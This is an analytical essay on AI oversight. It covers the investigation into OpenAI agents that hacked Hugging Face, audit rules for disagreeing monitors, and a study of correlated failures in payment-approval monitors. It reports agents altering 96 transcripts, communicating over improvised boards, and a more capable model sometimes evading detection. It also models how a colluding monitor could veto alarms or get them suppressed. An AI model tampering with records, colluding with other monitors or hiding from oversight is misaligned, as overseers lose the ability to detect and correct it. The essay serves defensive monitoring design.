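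OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts from OpenAI's own records. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI was referring only to some kinds of tampering. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's account before they published theirs, so they couldn't address the difference.

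An operator in this position needs to settle the question, because a monitor that reads a false record can clear a harmful action without making a mistake itself. If both of the shop's monitors read a false record of an agent's edit, they could agree that the edit was safe, and their agreement would not be evidence that it was.

The agents' written reasoning in the transcripts seems not to have been tampered with. Sol searched for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning and found no evidence of any. An investigator can therefore compare the action an agent said it was about to take with the action in the record, and look closely at any mismatch. This works only while agents don't falsify their reasoning, and the search that found no falsification relied on Sol.

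### What each check could rule out

Wijk and colleagues tested whether they had the right transcripts by tracing messages back to their authors. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had Sol search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Sol found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely author for six, and neither for one. With one failure in 100, they could be 95% confident that agents outside their set wrote less than about 5% of the messages.

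The check rules out a large group of missing agents, but not a small one, since 5% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages is more than 3,000. It also can't reveal messages that agents deleted or sent elsewhere. The investigators knew that agents had used other channels, although these probably carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. The check also doesn't show whether Sol interpreted the transcripts correctly.

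An earlier round of tracing had changed the course of the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators took 15 random messages about the attack, they could trace only three to transcripts in that set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple text search. Reading the original 285 transcripts, however carefully, would not have revealed how much was missing. OpenAI's success in tracing three more messages also shows that a failed search may be the searcher's fault.

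The investigators also checked Sol's work by reading many messages and parts of many transcripts, usually parts that Sol had pointed out. This can expose false claims but not omissions, because someone who reads only what Sol selects doesn't see what it left out. The investigators also read some passages at random, which avoids that problem but usually misses rare events. If five of the 1,300 transcripts contained a serious attempt to deceive people, someone who read 30 whole transcripts at random would have only about an 11% chance of reading any of the five.

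Repeating an analysis with different instructions helps with errors that vary from run to run. Wijk and colleagues searched for deception three times, on progressively larger sets of transcripts, and follow-up work on an earlier search uncovered the altered records it had missed. But every search used Sol, so the searches may share errors. If three runs of one model had an error correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to only about 1.07 independent runs. This problem appeared in the second opinion on the harmful change to Hugging Face's repository, where the reviewer was even more forgiving than the first analyst.

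The most convincing check was on the timing of agents' actions, a much simpler matter than deception. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators worked with Sol to estimate the times from the occasional moments when an agent had looked up the time. They then hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and compared each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions as an outside check. The known times cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy where they are sparse, and one estimate there was about nine hours off. Still, the investigators could compare these estimates with correct answers, which they never had for Sol's judgements about deception.

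### Checks that the case suggests

Before the analysis begins, people could test the AI analyst by confirming 50 passages in which an agent deceives someone, mixing them with ordinary material, and counting how many the analyst reports. They should also read how it describes each one, since an analyst can report an event and still excuse it. Real passages from the incident would be better than invented ones, because the analyst is less likely to recognise them as a test.

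An analyst from another developer wouldn't be a copy of any suspect, so the investigators would have less reason to worry that it was protecting a copy of itself. It might still make the same mistakes, since frontier models from different developers share many errors, and it might be lenient towards AI systems in general. OpenAI is also unlikely to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor, for reasons of confidentiality. It could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable than Sol.

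Simple programs can also do part of the work. The text search that selected the second set of transcripts involved no judgement about any agent's motives, so leniency couldn't affect it. A program that counts messages or compares two logs can still contain a bug, but a person can find it by reading the program. Sol wrote many of the rules that sorted the board's messages into categories, and the investigators say they aren't fully confident that all of these rules work as intended.

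Better analysts can't make up for records that the agents could have altered, so the system that records an action should sit outside the environment where the agent works, and the agent shouldn't be able to write to it. The operator can also store a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the entry later. But an entry that was false from the start will still match its fingerprint.

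To find entries that were false from the start, the investigator needs a record from another source. Hugging Face kept its own log of the attack and had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 events in it. An event that appears in that log but not in the transcripts would point to a missing agent or an altered entry, and the comparison wouldn't depend on Sol's opinion. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines but focused on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Hugging Face's records aren't a perfect reference, because the agents had gained high-level access to some of its systems.

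At the online shop, the equivalent would be the web server's log of who opened which invoice. If the log shows that a customer opened a stranger's invoice just after an agent tested its edit, and the agent wrote in its transcript that the test found nothing wrong, the operator has a contradiction to investigate without trusting either monitor.

### Who set the terms

Outside investigators depend on the developer for access, so critics can fairly question their independence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but the difference is small in practice because almost every transcript they reviewed dates from July 7 or later.

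They also report that they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than 100.

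METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of Sol worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Other terms favoured independence. The investigators could publish the scope and conditions of their work, and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They report no such removals except those they note. OpenAI also invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. By the end they had over a thousand unredacted transcripts and had spoken in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. If OpenAI had wanted the investigators only for show, it probably would not have given them the second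 set of transcripts, which revealed much more about what the agents had done.

The exclusions matter most for explaining why the early alarms had so little effect. Outsiders have examined what the agents did, but only OpenAI has publicly described how its staff responded on June 27 and July 5. Its decision to let the test continue after the first alarm is at least as important to the failure of oversight as anything the agents wrote to each other.

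The investigators also could not establish whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026, and the investigators note reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. If such boards are common, other operators may have some that their monitors haven't noticed. Operators can quickly check the places where agents can leave files, looking for text that no person or authorised program put there.

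## Deciding what to do when monitors disagree or stay silent

An operator usually has to act before anyone knows why two monitors disagreed. Control protocols, which are procedures for using a model that may be working against its operator, commonly require a human audit or block the action when a split is suspicious. Whether every split deserves that response depends on what audits cost, how much harm they prevent, and what happens if the strong monitor is dishonest.

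### Four rules for calling an auditor

The shop could use any of four rules to decide which cases to send to a person. The last column applies if the strong monitor clears every harmful action.

| A person audits | Audits a month | Hours, at ten minutes each | Harm caught, honest strong monitor | Harm caught, colluding strong monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any flag | 29,892 | 4,982 | 95 of 100 | 50 |
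| Every flag from the weak monitor | 20,048 | 3,341 | 50 | 50 |
| Every flag from the strong monitor | 10,089 | 1,682 | 90 | 0 |
| Only actions that both flag | 245 | 41 | 45 | 0 |

An operator who audits only the strong monitor's flags gives that monitor a veto, because no person reviews the actions it clears. Requiring both monitors to flag an action also gives the strong monitor a veto, and only protects agents from false accusations. Auditing only the strong monitor's flags seems sensible if that monitor is honest. Adding the cases that only the weak monitor flagged would catch five more harmful actions, and each would take about 660 hours to find.

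If the strong monitor can veto the weak monitor's flags, a dishonest strong monitor reduces the monthly catch from 90 to zero. Without the veto, the catch falls from 95 to 50. The weak monitor's flags therefore add five catches in a month when the strong monitor is honest and 50 in a month when it colludes. If the chance of collusion is p, they add 5 + 45p catches on average, which is 5.45 when p is 1% and 9.5 when it is 10%. A small chance of collusion barely changes the average, so the case for auditing these flags rests mostly on how bad the harm could be.

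An audit is worth doing when the chance of harm multiplied by the loss the audit would prevent exceeds the audit's cost. Suppose an audit takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, which costs $15. Edits with a joint flag are harmful about one time in five, so auditing one is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about $80. The threshold is about $3,300 for a strong-only flag and about $59,000 for a weak-only flag, or $6,000 if the strong monitor is colluding. A leak of customers' invoices could easily cost more than $59,000, but a broken page layout wouldn't. The shop could therefore audit any flag on an edit to access checks and rely on the strong monitor for cosmetic changes.

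### Payment monitors that failed together

These rules count flags, but counting can mislead when monitors fail in groups. Engineers who run copies of a service on several computers often plan for a certain number of failures, such as any one of three computers. Fault-tolerance theory also allows them to list which sets of components could fail together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applied this idea to monitors that must approve a payment before an AI agent can make it.

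The study calls an approval rule safe if it never lets a bad payment through and live if it never blocks a good one. It used three sources of evidence: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) each checked payments against each source, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor saw the proposed payment, the agent's note justifying it, and just one of the sources.

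Zanolini then tried to fool the monitors with falsified evidence and misleading text, and recorded which ones gave the wrong verdict on the same case. A pilot with 2,200 test cases suggested a pattern. He settled his predictions before testing them on 6,560 new cases.

The pattern depended on the direction of the error. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases, the monitors that wrongly approved the fraud all read the same source, and all four models were vulnerable. When monitors wrongly blocked a correct payment, the cause was usually misleading text in the agent's note, which all of them read. The affected groups had eight to ten members spread across all three sources. Ministral was the most easily misled, blocking at least half of the correct payments under all 38 targeted attempts. Qwen did so under 17, Llama under nine and Gemma under none.

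Sharing a source predicted which monitors failed together, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sharing a model family (0.01) and making the same mistakes on ordinary payments (−0.11) predicted little. An operator who measures how often monitors' mistakes coincide on ordinary cases may therefore not learn which monitors an attacker can mislead together. However, the monitors made few mistakes on ordinary payments, so there was little overlap to measure.

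Since frauds fooled only the readers of one source, Zanolini proposed approving a payment when the monitors that approve it have read at least two sources between them. He compared this rule with several kinds of vote:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote, weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

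The two-source rule and the weighted vote each let through about 0.1% of frauds. Nearly all the correct payments in the test came with an attempt to get them blocked, so these percentages would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

Another of the study's main predictions failed. Zanolini had predicted that some rule over the twelve monitors would be both safe and live against every attack he measured. Let M be all the monitors, A any group that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any group that an attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A safe and live rule exists only if A and R together never include everyone:

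A ∪ R ≠ M, for every such A and R

Suppose an attack makes some monitors block a correct payment. If a fraud could fool all the monitors that still approve it, the fraud could produce exactly the same approvals, so no rule based on those approvals can tell the two cases apart. In one attack, ten monitors blocked correct payments and two still approved them. Both of those two read the invoice, so a falsified invoice could have fooled them.

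Adding a simple program that compares payment details with the company's record solved the problem for every attack in the study. Persuasive text can't change the program's result, though a falsified record still could. With this thirteenth monitor, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%. Zanolini concedes that three such programs, reading three independent records, could have done the whole job without AI. Programs like this can't judge a contract clause or most code changes, so those tasks need AI monitors.

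In a further test without fixed predictions, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the misleading text in all but one case. They still relied on falsified records, so even these more capable models needed separate evidence. Opus 5.5 also refused 30% of correct payments when something in the evidence suggested tampering, while the others refused none. If every monitor had to approve, those refusals would block many correct payments.

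### Why another source can be worth more than another monitor

Ten monitors that read the same false invoice can all be wrong for the same reason. One monitor that reads the supplier's record instead can expose the error, even if it is a weaker model. The shop's weak and strong monitors could share an error in this way because both read the agent's edit and its comments. A program that tries to open a stranger's invoice on a test copy of the site would help more than a third model reading the same edit. The program couldn't analyze the code, but its result wouldn't change because of a reassuring comment.

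However, Zanolini's monitors were honest but misled. If monitors collude, the ones that fail together may be those that share a model rather than a source. Three copies of the shop's agent could read three different records and all approve a harmful edit, and their approval would satisfy the two-source rule.

An operator can plan for colluding models and false records together. Suppose nine monitors come from three developers, and one monitor from each developer reads each of three records. If one developer's models collude and one record is false, five of the nine monitors could approve a harmful action, which is a majority. The theory suggests a different rule, which would refuse this action because it refuses any action whose approvals could all be explained by one developer and one record. If the same five monitors instead blocked a harmless action, the four that approved it would come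 from two developers and read two records. No pairing of one developer with one record covers all four, so the action would go ahead. Zanolini shows that no vote in this arrangement, even a weighted one, can both refuse the harmful action and allow the harmless one.

Two monitors aren't enough when either could wrongly approve or wrongly block an action. If both must approve, one faulty monitor can block everything, and if one approval is enough, a faulty monitor can let a harmful action through. When any f monitors may fail, a rule that stops harmful actions and still allows harmless ones needs at least 2f + 1 monitors, so allowing for one failure takes three.

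### A third reader for disputed mammograms

Breast screening in England uses a human version of this arrangement. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) covers a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 screening centres.

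| Who is recalled | Women | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the first reader would recall | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Everyone either reader would recall | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Those recalled after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

Arbitration led to fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have made. The process found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Those 627 tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so finding them may have helped less than one might expect from their number. The count also leaves out any cancer that arbitration wrongly dismissed. An operator has the same difficulty with cleared cases, because nobody follows them up unless the harm appears later.

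Arbitration is practical in screening partly because a disputed case is fairly likely to matter. Of the 11,562 women flagged only by the second reader, about one in 18 had a cancer that the programme found. At the shop, one in 219 edits flagged only by the strong monitor is harmful, compared with about one in 4,000 flagged only by the weak monitor. A person who arbitrated every disagreement there would spend nearly all their time on harmless edits.

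The shop's third reader needs to be a person or a system with its own evidence, such as the test that tries to open a stranger's invoice. If the shop instead used a copy of the strong monitor, the two could outvote the weak monitor every time, which would restore the strong monitor's veto.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An audit is only the mildest response. If acting needlessly would cause a loss of C and failing to act on a real problem would cause a loss of L, acting is better when the chance of a real problem is above C ÷ (C + L). A response that takes little effort and is easy to undo therefore needs little evidence. Shutting down a deployment usually needs more, unless L is enormous.

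| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost if nothing was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the case | A split, or a random draw from cleared cases | Ten minutes |
| Block the action | A credible flag on an action that would be hard to undo | A delay, or some lost work |
| Replace the monitor | Repeated misses on confirmed harm, or verdicts that change with the author's identity | New tests, and perhaps a worse monitor |
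| Stop the deployment | Confirmed harm that no monitor reported, with no good limit on how much more there is | All the agents' useful work |
| Pause training | A model in training crossed a security boundary, or the monitors can't cover the run | Days or weeks of delay |

If the shop permanently refused every edit that both monitors flag, it would stop 45 harmful edits and 200 harmless ones a month. That is worthwhile if allowing a harmful edit is more than about 4.4 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Holding these edits until someone audits them is usually better, since this only delays the harmless ones.

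An operator can replace a monitor without proving that it was dishonest. Suppose people confirm 20 harmful actions, chosen without regard to the strong monitor's verdicts, and the monitor missed eight. If its miss rate were still the 10% measured in tests, it would miss eight or more in only about one in 2,400 such samples. The operator should stop relying on it for that kind of harm, whatever caused the misses.

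The cause of a monitor's failure affects what the operator does next. A monitor with a blind spot may still be useful elsewhere, alongside a specialised check for what it misses. If collusion is a serious possibility, people, not other copies of the monitor, have to recheck what it cleared. When the monitor is a copy of the agent, the finding also counts against the agent. That could justify stopping the deployment before anyone has established whether the failure was intentional.

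Silence alone is a reason to check the logs and plant a few test cases, but seldom a reason to stop everything. If the monitors miss the planted cases, or the records stopped arriving, the operator should treat that period as unmonitored. If monitors only raise alarms, a broken monitor's silence counts as clearance. Zanolini's system instead counted a missing or unreadable verdict as a refusal to approve. The shop could require explicit approval for every edit to an access check, so that a broken monitor would delay those edits rather than let them through.

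### What developers have committed to

OpenAI published the most specific of these rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's layered monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

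This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, staff had let the hacking test run on after an early alarm. If the rule had applied and the alarm had counted as top priority, they would have had to show that the alarm was false. But the rule covers only flagged cases. OpenAI doesn't say in that document how high a miss rate would make its monitors inadequate, so the rule gives no guidance on what to do when they stay silent.

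By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, it also required monitoring of all other tool use. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends monitoring to most internal and external deployments and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

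The system was tested in practice at least once, in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (Business Today) reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since added an automatic stop for such cases and a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Both are useful against a fast-moving agent, but only if someone or something notices the problem.

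OpenAI has also used several of the stronger responses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after turning those failures into new tests and adding a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and doesn't mention disagreement between monitors.

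OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave an earlier basis for acting during development. It requires safeguards once a model in development reaches a Critical level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether the monitors would notice if it did it.

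A safety case could bring those questions together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

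OpenAI's proposals include live monitoring tuned to miss little, alerts that can pause a run automatically, records that nobody can alter, and limits on how often models may recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. Anyone whose argument relies on monitors should also state how often all the monitors miss the same planted case, and how much harm they would still catch if the strongest one were dishonest. For the shop, they would still catch 50% of the harm if people audit every weak flag, and none if people audit only strong ones.

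Better monitoring rules may also have to make up for models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and sometimes avoided detection when instructed to. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

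The same overview reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would reduce the count, but so would a lower catch rate. If monitors caught 80% of serious misbehaviour in Sol and 40% in Astra, flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. Such a large drop in the catch rate seems unlikely, because the monitors also read the model's actions and OpenAI has other evidence of improvement. Still, we can't tell from the flag count how much Astra improved until someone measures the catch rate for each model.

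OpenAI's leaders later proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds, and that the conditions for crossing the lowest one should focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle how to enforce the thresholds. It would base them partly on how well a model predicts text, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

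Outsiders can judge such decisions only if companies disclose what led to them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI published a framework in September for reporting misaligned behaviour, sometimes before it has finished investigating, along with six previously undisclosed incidents. Senior safety staff decide which reports need further investigation, and OpenAI says it still wants more objective criteria for disclosure.

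### Too many alarms to read

Auditing every flag at the shop would take more than 30 people working full time. They would find one harmful edit in about 315 audits, and by the end of a week many would probably be approving cases without reading them closely. Auditors can therefore catch less under a rule that exhausts them than under a modest rule that they follow carefully. But tuning the monitors to raise a manageable number of flags could remove the ones that would expose a dishonest monitor.

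The results depend heavily on how the operator tunes the monitors. Suppose the shop raises the weak monitor's threshold, which lowers its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% and its catch rate from 50% to 30%. Auditing every flagged action then takes about 12,100 audits a month, down from 29,892. If the strong monitor is honest, the shop catches 93 harmful actions, down from 95. If the strong monitor colludes, the shop catches 30, down from 50. The shop's monthly results would show only the smaller loss, because the larger one occurs only if the strong monitor colludes.

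Even so, raising the threshold could make collusion easier to find. Only about 2,000 weak-only flags would remain, and if the strong monitor were colluding, about one in 67 would be harmful, compared with one in 400 before. An auditor could read all of them in about 330 hours. The shop would lose some protection against subtle edits, but it would have a realistic chance of using the flags that remained. The tradeoff depends on the monitor, so the operator should measure it on cases that people have audited.

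Tuning the weak monitor to agree with the strong one is much more dangerous. If the shop suppresses any type of alarm that the strong monitor nearly always clears, a colluding strong monitor can get a type of alarm suppressed by consistently clearing it. The shop never meant to give it that power, and the rising agreement rate will look like progress.

Layered systems can create the same veto. In OpenAI's system, according to Business Today, investigative agents read the full transcript and help decide whether a case needs a person. Some filtering is unavoidable at that scale. To keep those agents from having the final say, the operator can send human auditors a random sample of the cases the agents close and reserve time for reviewing it, even in weeks when the alarms alone would fill the auditors' schedule.
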